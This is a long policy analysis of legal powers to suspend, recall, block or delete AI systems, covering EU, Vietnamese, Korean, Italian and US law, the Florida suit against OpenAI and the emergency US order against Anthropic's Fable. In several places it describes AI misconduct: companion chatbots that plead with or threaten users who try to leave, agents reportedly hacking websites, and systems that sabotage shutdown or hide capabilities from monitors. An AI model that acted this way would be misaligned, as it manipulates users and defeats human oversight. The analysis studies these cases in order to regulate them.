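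The figure of seven in 40 depends partly on how Perez counts. Twelve of the instruments are international texts, technical standards or company frameworks, most of which could not bind anyone. Another 13 are similar US state statutes on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately. If these statutes counted as one, seven of the 16 national and regional instruments would contain a binding stop. The survey shows that laws written for AI rarely provide a stop, but it leaves out general data-protection and consumer law, under which authorities have acted against AI systems.

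Perez's more important finding is that, of the seven instruments, only those of the EU and Vietnam and the older of the two Korean acts provide for halting a system while it is running. In the EU, this power belongs to private parties. A high-risk system must have a stop button or similar control for the person who oversees it, but no public authority can operate it. A deployer must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. However, the deployer depends heavily on instructions the provider wrote and often cannot inspect the model.

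Vietnam and Korea give public officials more direct powers:

| Law | What allows an order | Who can give it | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A system that presents a risk and breaches the Act | National authority or AI Office | Correction, withdrawal or recall |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | A serious incident | State management agencies | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment |
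| Korea's informatization act, Article 60 | Imminent harm to life or body | Head of any central government agency | Emergency shutdown |
| Korea's AI act, Article 40 | A breach found by investigation | Minister of Science and ICT | An end to the breach, or its correction |

Vietnam's law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law surveyed.

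Vietnam's authorities have a broader power over systems that were already running. They can request that such a system stop if they determine that it poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. This power is transitional and ends on 1 March 2027 for most systems and on 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. After that, the authorities seem to need a serious incident, a requirement poorly suited to dependence that builds up without any single event.

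Korea's emergency shutdown provision dates from 2020 and could be faster than anything in the EU procedure. A company that receives a request must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that the provision would work well, because any central agency can make the request and no institution is responsible for preparing for one. The provision would suit a chatbot that is urging users to kill themselves, but not one that only makes them dependent. Korea's newer act took effect in January 2026 and covers breaches of safety duties, but the minister must investigate before giving an order.

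Neither Korea nor Vietnam offers a complete model for protecting human agency. EU law covers fundamental rights, which is broader than Korea's focus on life and body, but an EU authority has to prove a breach. Vietnam's transitional power allows early action, subject to a test of serious harm, and would be worth making permanent if companies could challenge an order quickly.

### A recall power for companion chatbots

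The United States has no recall authority for companion chatbots. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a policy brief from the US think tank Brookings, proposes creating one as part of a public-health system for these products. Bernstein identifies three layers of harm: missing safeguards against dangers such as suicide, designs that create dependence, and damage to children's social development and adults' social skills.

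Bernstein would require companies to get approval before launching a new AI companion. They would have to show that it has working safeguards, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Because so many companions are already on sale, Bernstein considers recall the more urgent tool. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency could hold the power. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and changes in use, such as changes in the hours people spend with a chatbot.

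US law treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would instead judge a product by its effect on health. This would stop a company from escaping regulation by calling its product entertainment, but it could also cover games, social media and general assistants. The agency would need a threshold, such as evidence of serious harm or heavy emotional use, to keep the system manageable.

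The argument for a mandatory power rests on competition. A company that makes its chatbot less addictive may lose users to rivals that do not, so Bernstein wants a minimum standard for all of them. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, but Bernstein argues that companies cooperate because they know an agency could order a recall. The same reasoning applies to Article 79, which gives a company up to 15 working days to act before the authority does.

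Critics can object that foreign companies would ignore a US recall. Bernstein proposes requiring Apple and Google to remove non-compliant apps from their US stores, and perhaps restricting payments as well, although users could still reach a service's website. Critics may also say that reporting is too burdensome. Bernstein replies that companies already collect usage data for advertising and training. That is a good answer for hours of use but a weaker one for clinical harm, since a company may not know what happens to users after they log off.

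Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on AI companions for minors, such as the GUARD Act, are really recalls, because companies could bring the products back once they had made them safe. This is persuasive for New York's S9051, which lists unsafe features that a company could remove. It is less persuasive for the GUARD Act, because an ordinary recall follows a finding that a particular product is defective, while this bill would exclude a whole class of products from the start. A company could return to the market for minors only with a product that no longer simulates companionship. That may be good policy, but calling it a recall obscures the fact that teenagers would lose access to AI companions.

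### Drugs, cars and the Tesla recall

Drug regulation supports Bernstein's claim that a refusal need not be final. The FDA first responds to more than a third of drug applications with a letter listing deficiencies, which the company can correct before applying again. Of 21 new drugs that received such letters in 2023, the FDA had approved 11 by the end of 2024.

The comparison with drugs is weaker on what companies can prove. A drug has a fixed formula and a known dose, so the product sold is the same as the one tested. A provider can change a chatbot every week, and each user has a different conversation with it. Bernstein accepts that products change after approval and therefore wants them monitored throughout their life. But the agency would still have to decide which changes need a new approval. Requiring one for every change would make companies slow to fix dangerous behaviour, but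 without any such requirement they might soon replace the approved version with an unapproved one.

Some of Bernstein's conditions are far easier to test than others. An audit can check in days whether a chatbot responds safely to talk of suicide or pleads with users who want to leave, but no short trial can show that it will not displace friendships over several years. The very large trials needed to detect rare, severe harm could also keep small companies out of the market. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks, whereas Bernstein's three conditions concern only harm. An approval system for companion chatbots should count relief from loneliness as a benefit if the company can demonstrate it.

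A workable first step would be to require approval only for features that an agency can test before launch, and to rely on monitoring and recall for harms that develop slowly.

Car recalls offer a closer comparison, because manufacturers can now repair some defects remotely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis but carried out the recall. Owners kept their cars and received a software update that added warnings and checks to keep drivers attentive.

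This defect is more like the harm from a companion chatbot than a faulty brake is, because it involved the product's effect on its user's attention and behaviour. Bernstein considers chatbots well suited to this kind of recall because a provider could remove a harmful feature, such as the pleas, without users having to do anything.

"Recall" means different things in US car law and the EU AI Act. In US car law it covers repairs, so a recalled product can stay in use throughout. The EU AI Act would normally treat a software update like Tesla's as corrective action, not a recall. A US agency that recalled a companion chatbot might therefore only change its behaviour, while an EU recall would switch it off.

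A remote repair can also fail without anyone noticing at first. In April 2024 the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's update was adequate, after further crashes involving updated cars. It noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy for drivers to reverse. An update to a companion chatbot could fail similarly if a setting let users turn the pleas back on, or if the update replaced them with the "one more thing" message. An order should therefore specify the behaviour that must stop, however the chatbot words it, and require the company to apply the change to every account.

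## Suspension and model deletion under data-protection and consumer law

Since 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has ordered three chatbot companies to stop handling Italians' data, though no authority appears to have removed a chatbot under the EU AI Act. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy AI models under a 1938 consumer-protection rule.

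Authorities can act quickly under data-protection and consumer law because these laws apply to any company that handles personal data or sells to consumers. The US privacy group EPIC writes in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "no law has an AI exemption." An authority does not have to decide whether a chatbot is high-risk or a companion before it acts.

Many harmful systems still keep running. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped a system that did informational, economic or societal harm, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional rather than technical.

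### Three Italian orders

The first case concerned Replika, a companion chatbot made by the US company Luka. On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority limit or ban processing. A chatbot on a company's servers cannot answer people without processing what they type, so such an order works as a suspension.

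The Garante worried that Replika's intended effect on users' moods could endanger children and emotionally fragile people. But the breaches it cited concerned data: Luka had no valid legal basis for using children's data, gave users too little information and did not check their ages. After 140 days the authority lifted the order on conditions that included an age gate and a better privacy notice. In April 2025 it fined Luka EUR 5 million for the original breaches and found the age checks still deficient.

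None of this made Replika less likely to create attachment in adults. Luka removed erotic conversation for all users worldwide in February 2023, but the Italian order had not required it.

The ChatGPT case moved faster. On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president signed an urgent order without hearing OpenAI first. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting data to train its models and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people. OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day, although some got round the block.

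On 11 April the Garante set conditions for ChatGPT's return, and the service resumed on 28 April, four weeks after the block began. By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The conditions did not cover how ChatGPT persuaded, flattered or advised users.

In late 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI EUR 15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, almost three years after the changes to ChatGPT. The Garante's earlier suspension of ChatGPT had worked because OpenAI preferred negotiating to staying out of Italy, and no court had to decide whether that suspension was lawful.

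DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was harder to restrict. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the companies behind it what data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the following day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

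So the main practical effect came a day before the order, and was incomplete because installed copies of the app could still connect. The data-protection case led to no change in the product. Italy's competition authority, which enforces consumer law, achieved more. It opened a case in June 2025 over the risk of false answers and closed it around the end of the year, after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings.

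### What data-protection law leaves alone

A company can correct a data-protection violation without changing how its product treats people. For example, Ember, the hypothetical AI companion, threatens to harm itself when users leave. If its maker published a fully compliant privacy notice, checked ages and obtained valid consent, the Garante would lose its usual grounds for action, but the threats would continue.

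An authority could also argue, more ambitiously, that using someone's confessions to stop them leaving breaches the GDPR's requirement to process data fairly. Guidelines on deceptive design in social media, which Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2023, already describe "emotional steering", including when users try to close an account. The guidelines were not written for chatbots, but the argument would suit the student whose companion pleads with him not to delete his account, because he has a right to have his data erased. It would be weaker against pleas at an ordinary goodbye, when the user is not exercising a data right.

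The speed of the Italian orders also depended on where the companies were based. The authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. None of the three companies had such an establishment at the time, so the Garante could act alone. OpenAI has since made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, and the Irish authority now leads. Other authorities can still take urgent measures under Article 66 of the GDPR, but only in their own territory and for up to three months.

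An order against a company also does not reach people who have downloaded an open-weight model and run it at home, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household use. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its main models, so this gap existed from the day of the order.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

Consumer law bears more directly on human agency than data-protection law does, because it concerns how companies influence people's choices. US federal law prohibits deceptive and unfair practices, and most states have similar statutes. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

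Deception would be hard to prove in the student's case because he knows the chatbot is software. An unfairness claim looks more promising because the plea has no obvious benefit to weigh against the harm. The company would answer that he could have closed the app, and that under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

The authority would therefore do better to measure financial loss. If the student pays $20 a month and the plea delays his cancellation by three months, he loses $60. Across 100,000 subscribers, the same delay would cost $6 million, and under the 1980 statement a small harm to many people can be substantial. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulation, this test does not require proof that the technique was purposeful, though the authority would still need evidence that the pleas delay cancellations.

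The FTC has already acted against a company in another industry for making it hard to leave. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The settlement also required an easy way to cancel. A chatbot's emotional pleas to stay differ from a confusing series of web pages, but a lawyer could argue the two cases in much the same way.

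### Orders to delete a model

A company that trains a model on data it should not have had keeps much of the benefit even after deleting the data. The FTC has therefore ordered some companies to destroy their models too.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. It also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which is weak proof.

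The case against Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, concerned how a system was used more than how it was trained. From 2012 to 2020, the chain used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected thieves. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers because of its alerts. In December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, and had to delete the images it had collected and the models built from them.

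Both orders took away what the companies had gained improperly, but they came too late to protect anyone from a system in use. Everalbum had closed its app in August 2020, and Rite Aid had stopped using its system more than three years before the settlement. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a newer model trained without its users' photos.

A closer precedent for companion chatbots is the FTC's 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. Its owner had collected children's data without proper parental consent and had to destroy the algorithms derived from it. A companion company that trained a model on young children's private chats could face the same order. But a replacement trained on lawfully obtained chats and rewarded for long conversations might produce just as many pleas to keep talking.

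No authority appears to have ordered the deletion of a large general-purpose model. However, the EU's data-protection authorities said jointly in December 2024 that they could order the erasure of a model developed with unlawfully processed data if milder measures were not enough. Such an order would be very hard to justify as a remedy for manipulation in one product if the same model also supported thousands of harmless ones.

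### The FTC's companion inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they develop, test and earn money from companion chatbots, including how they measure harm to children and profit from engagement. An authority would need this evidence to take action, but the FTC sought it under its power to conduct studies, which does not require it to suspect a breach.

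No report or charge appears to have followed by early December 2026. That is not unusual, since an earlier FTC study of social media and video companies took almost four years. The agency has also become more cautious about restricting AI products. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, citing the government's AI policy. States have been more active. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida then brought a much broader case against OpenAI.

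### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including unfair practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it could encourage self-harm and violence, weaken critical thinking and addict teenagers.

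Several allegations directly concern human agency. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and turned on by default, draws users further into conversation and simulates a personal connection. In the design-defect count, the state argues that OpenAI could have built a useful chatbot without the features that cause harm. This theory allows the state to challenge the design itself, which is rare in privacy cases.

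The complaint's evidence is uneven. It calls ChatGPT unreliable, citing a study that found errors in about 45% of AI answers about world events, but that figure covers several chatbots. Florida would also have to prove that ChatGPT caused the addiction and cognitive decline described in the complaint, rather than attracting people already prone to them.

The complaint also makes a simpler claim about children's data. It alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, that they can enter a false date of birth, and that OpenAI collects data from people who have no account. It argues that these practices breach the federal children's privacy law and are therefore unfair under state law. OpenAI responded that it had safeguards for young users, including a "more protective experience" and tools for parents (Claims Journal, 2026).

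Florida wants damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the penalty would be:

20,000 × $10,000 = $200 million

That is about 0.02% of OpenAI's value, which the complaint puts at $850 billion. The orders Florida seeks about the product could affect the company much more than the penalty would.

The first dispute was about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law, but Florida said its claims were all under state law. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) notes that the complaint cites the children's privacy law but makes no claim under it. In September the judge returned the case to Highlands County. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that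 she found the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a breach of federal law, and that federal law had not completely displaced those claims. By then more than three months had passed, and no court had considered how ChatGPT affects its users.

On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) sets out the requests, several of which go beyond what the complaint specifically asked for.

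| Subject | Complaint, 1 June | Motion, 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about safety | No more misrepresentation or failure to warn | No misrepresentation of safety, reliability or accuracy |
| Data from children under 13 | No collection without notice, parental consent and other safeguards | No collection without parental consent and other safeguards |
| Use by minors | No specific request | No use of ChatGPT by minors in Florida |
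| New models | No specific request | No development without independent safety guardrails |
| Human-like manner | No specific request | Limits, including on first-person language |
| Long conversations | No specific request | No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged |

The complaint also makes a general request for an end to all unlawful practices, so Florida can argue that it always intended to cover these subjects. OpenAI can respond that a temporary order should not give the state more than it requested in a permanent one.

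The motion relies heavily on security incidents. It describes OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hack US government websites. It also cites a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. These incidents support the request about new models, but they provide almost no evidence on whether a chatbot that says "I" makes teenagers dependent on it.

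The requests also differ in how easily a court could supervise them. An inspector could use test accounts to check whether ChatGPT encourages users to prolong conversations, and the request to stop this comes closest to protecting people like the student. The request about new models would put a county court in charge of research carried out largely in California, and OpenAI would surely contest that.

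Florida argues that OpenAI has already publicly endorsed such limits and asked the government to "tie them to the mast". OpenAI's public answer did not address the individual requests. A spokesperson told Walker and Lotz that safe development starts with what companies do themselves, and that OpenAI wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". This is a reasonable point about competition, since a teenager who loses ChatGPT can open another chatbot, but a poor defence to a claim that OpenAI's own product breaks the law.

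Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks such cases, lists the motion as the latest step and the case as still under deliberation. The September decision on jurisdiction therefore appears to be the latest ruling, and no injunction appears to be in force in early December 2026. If the court grants one, Scribner expects OpenAI either to change ChatGPT or to stop offering some services in Florida, perhaps by limiting features based on users' location.

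Florida differs from Italy mainly in who can issue the order. The Garante could suspend ChatGPT on its own authority and defend the decision later, while Florida's attorney general has to persuade a judge first. Needing a judge's approval protects companies from a hasty or political order, but it also meant that no court order changed ChatGPT for more than two months after a motion that Florida considered urgent.

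### Private lawsuits as a cost

Private plaintiffs can make a harmful chatbot design expensive by suing, though they cannot order the chatbot off the market. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the design claims and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

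Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms are confidential and do not appear to have changed the product. Character.AI made the important changes earlier, while it still faced a trial. It announced a separate model for teenagers two months after Garcia sued, and it ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025. Because of the settlements, no appeal court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product, so the next family to sue has to argue the point again.

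OpenAI's record is similar. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls 34 days later. The lawsuit probably hastened the controls, but the FTC opened its inquiry in the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any settlement that changed ChatGPT.

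Some plaintiffs ask courts for more than money. In April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for an immediate restraining order and faster access to evidence (Edelson PC, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order*, 2026). Such an order usually protects only the plaintiff, while a regulator's settlement can cover every customer, as Amazon's did.

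OpenAI has strong arguments where a user harmed someone else. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man killed in the attack has told a federal court that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation after reading the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

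Whether lawsuits restrict a design depends on what it earns. Suppose a feature brings in $50 million a year and gravely harms ten people, each of whom has a 20% chance of winning a $5 million settlement:

10 × 0.2 × $5 million = $10 million

The company is still $40 million better off with the feature. Punitive damages, bad publicity or damaging internal documents could turn that gain into a loss, and a small company might not survive even one case. But the calculation includes only people whose injuries are serious enough for a lawyer to take their case. The student has lost some evenings and perhaps $60. He could join a class action, in which many people sue together, unless the terms he accepted at sign-up require individual arbitration for every dispute.

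## Emergency orders and national blocking

Emergency orders can work much faster than Florida's lawsuit. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut off all users worldwide from two AI models within five hours of sending a letter. It cited national security and did not allege that either model had weakened anyone's agency. For regulators concerned with human agency, the case shows that a government can remove a widely used AI system within hours and may not have to explain much.

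### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a weakness in the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration.

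Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

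An order aimed at only some users can shut out others if the company does not know which users it covers. For example, an immediate order to exclude minors from a chatbot that has no age checks would probably shut out adults too. Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT affected only users in Italy because a company can estimate a user's location from their internet connection.

### Anthropic's objections

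Anthropic complied but disputed the order the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It considered the weakness narrow and said that other public models could produce the same results. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before release. Anthropic also argued that no provider can yet rule out every such weakness, so the same standard would stop nearly all new models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

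The administration gave a very different account. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the weakness grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

The later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the size of the risk. The company found that several weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, even before the company improved them. Both claims come from Anthropic, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Officials could have asked for the same comparison with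 other models before acting, although it would have taken more than a few hours.

### Export law and access to a chatbot

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice in which officials tell one company that it needs an export licence. The requirement applies immediately and without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control exports to China of semiconductors and the equipment for making them.

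This letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither would help an authority concerned that a chatbot manipulates its users.

Even for national security, the legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second provision concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country. It was also unclear whether anything had been exported, since a user abroad receives the model's answers but not the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud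 software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's legal framework as at least plausible on its face, because export law also covers information needed to use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. But the letter required a licence for the models as a whole, without identifying any such answers.

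No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. An emergency order can therefore achieve its purpose before a judge considers whether it was lawful, and the government can use the same legal theory again.

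### A return in stages

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners, US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after users had lost it.

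Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to report serious weaknesses quickly.

Perez notes that existing laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return. The staged return let the organisations with the strongest need go first, and it depended on a specific repair that the government could test. The terms were much less satisfactory. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The department neither defined a breach nor promised a hearing. Spencer Fane represented Legion,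 so it was not neutral, but members of Congress from both parties had similar concerns. On 18 June, four of them asked the department what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

### The Grok blocks

Internet providers usually carry out national blocks, and the blocked service keeps running in other countries. In January 2026, three governments in Southeast Asia blocked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers through the social network X. People had been using it to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised fakes without consent.

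Indonesia blocked Grok first, on 10 January, calling such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia followed on 11 January, after its communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards (TechNode Global, 2026). The companies' safeguards relied largely on users reporting images that had already been made. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January and treated the feature as a cybercrime.

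These governments could act quickly because they had already blocked online services over pornography, gambling and illegal sales. *Grok* (Trajano, 2026) describes the blocks as a practical use of existing law, and notes that the authorities said they would restore access once the companies obeyed national law and prevented the images in advance.

Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, after 12 days. X had met the regulator two days earlier and confirmed that it had added safeguards. Indonesia began restoring access at the end of January, after about three weeks, when X had promised improvements in writing. MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) lists these as stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal enforcement and a procedure for handling incidents. An Indonesian official called the promise "the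 basis for the evaluation, not the end of the monitoring process" (MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026)).

The blocks probably contributed to these changes, but they were not the only pressure, because the UK was investigating Grok at the same time. Both governments also relied heavily on X's assurances. According to Bernama, Malaysia's regulator acted on the company's explanations and "initial confirmation", subject to continued monitoring. A few test requests on the day Grok returned could have shown whether the safeguards worked.

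Trajano warns that separate national bans may lead users to get around them or move harmful content to less regulated services. Blocking a service is also a poor remedy for a single harmful feature if most of the service is useful.

### Four bills in Congress

The June order relied on powers that Congress had not written for chatbots. Four proposals would create a standing power to stop or block advanced AI models. None had become law by early December 2026, and like the GUARD Act, they will lapse if this Congress does not pass them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. The fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, dates from July.

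| Proposal | Who could order what | Trigger | Would harm to agency count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security could cut off users or shut a system down | A "covered incident", such as ten deaths or a loss of control | Only in unusual cases |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt | Unacceptable danger | Only if federal safety standards cover it |
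| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department could refuse to approve a release | Every release of an advanced model would need approval | Only if the approval tests cover it |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | A regulator in the Commerce Department could block a model | A model that the government finds dangerous | Probably not |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the most precise rules. It covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The Secretary could act after a system's unintended conduct had caused ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. The Secretary could also act if a system sabotaged a shutdown or hid capabilities from those who monitor it, even without any further harm. The order would have to be proportionate, and a company that ignored it could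 be fined up to $20 million a day.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill requires a report to Congress but sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. Hashim and colleagues describe no special appeal in the other three proposals, so a company would presumably have to use the ordinary courts.

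Read literally, the "loss-of-control scenario" trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act could cover harm to human agency. It applies whenever a system, outside testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A chatbot that learned during training to keep users from leaving might qualify. But if the company had deliberately told the chatbot to plead with users, the trigger would not apply because the goal was intended, even though the company's conduct would be worse. Most companion apps would not be covered anyway because they earn too little.

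The SAFE AI Act seems the most promising of the four for protecting agency. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards, which could include a test for manipulation. Emergency halts would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties, but this might not help users who become dependent, because they are not obviously third parties.

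The MONITOR Act would require the decision before release, when nobody yet relies on the model. This suits dangers that evaluators can test for in advance, but dependence may appear only after months of use. Under both the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, independent organisations rather than the government would do the checking.

The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. The original would have allowed emergency orders to suspend or restrict models, even those a company used only internally, and stopped states from passing certain new AI laws. The revised version leaves stronger state laws alone but sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the original would have required companies to report some incidents even if nobody was harmed, but would have let the government act only on large events. That limit matters for loss of agency, which seldom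 happens in one large event.

### Speed, error and political misuse

Delay can be costly when a system is doing serious harm. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users gravely harms 10,000 of them each year. In the hypothetical Ember case, 70 days passed between the start of the evaluation and the chatbot's removal from the national market. Over the same period, this larger chatbot would harm:

10,000 × 70 ÷ 365 ≈ 1,900 people

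An order on the first day could spare most of them if the authority is right and the harm stops when the service does. If the authority is wrong, 100 million people lose a useful product for nothing. An authority can often reduce this risk by switching off only the suspect feature, such as a chatbot's pleas.

The June order had few protections against error. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. But the government did not publish that evaluation, so outsiders could not compare it with Anthropic's. Competitors can also exploit a government that acts on complaints within a day, which is a good reason to test each complaint first.

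Regulators can more easily justify secrecy about a security weakness, because publishing the details could help attackers. That reason rarely applies to manipulation or induced dependence. Publishing a transcript of a chatbot pleading with users, for example, would warn users and show other companies what to avoid. An authority that protects human agency should therefore normally publish its reasons on the day it acts, leaving out users' private information.

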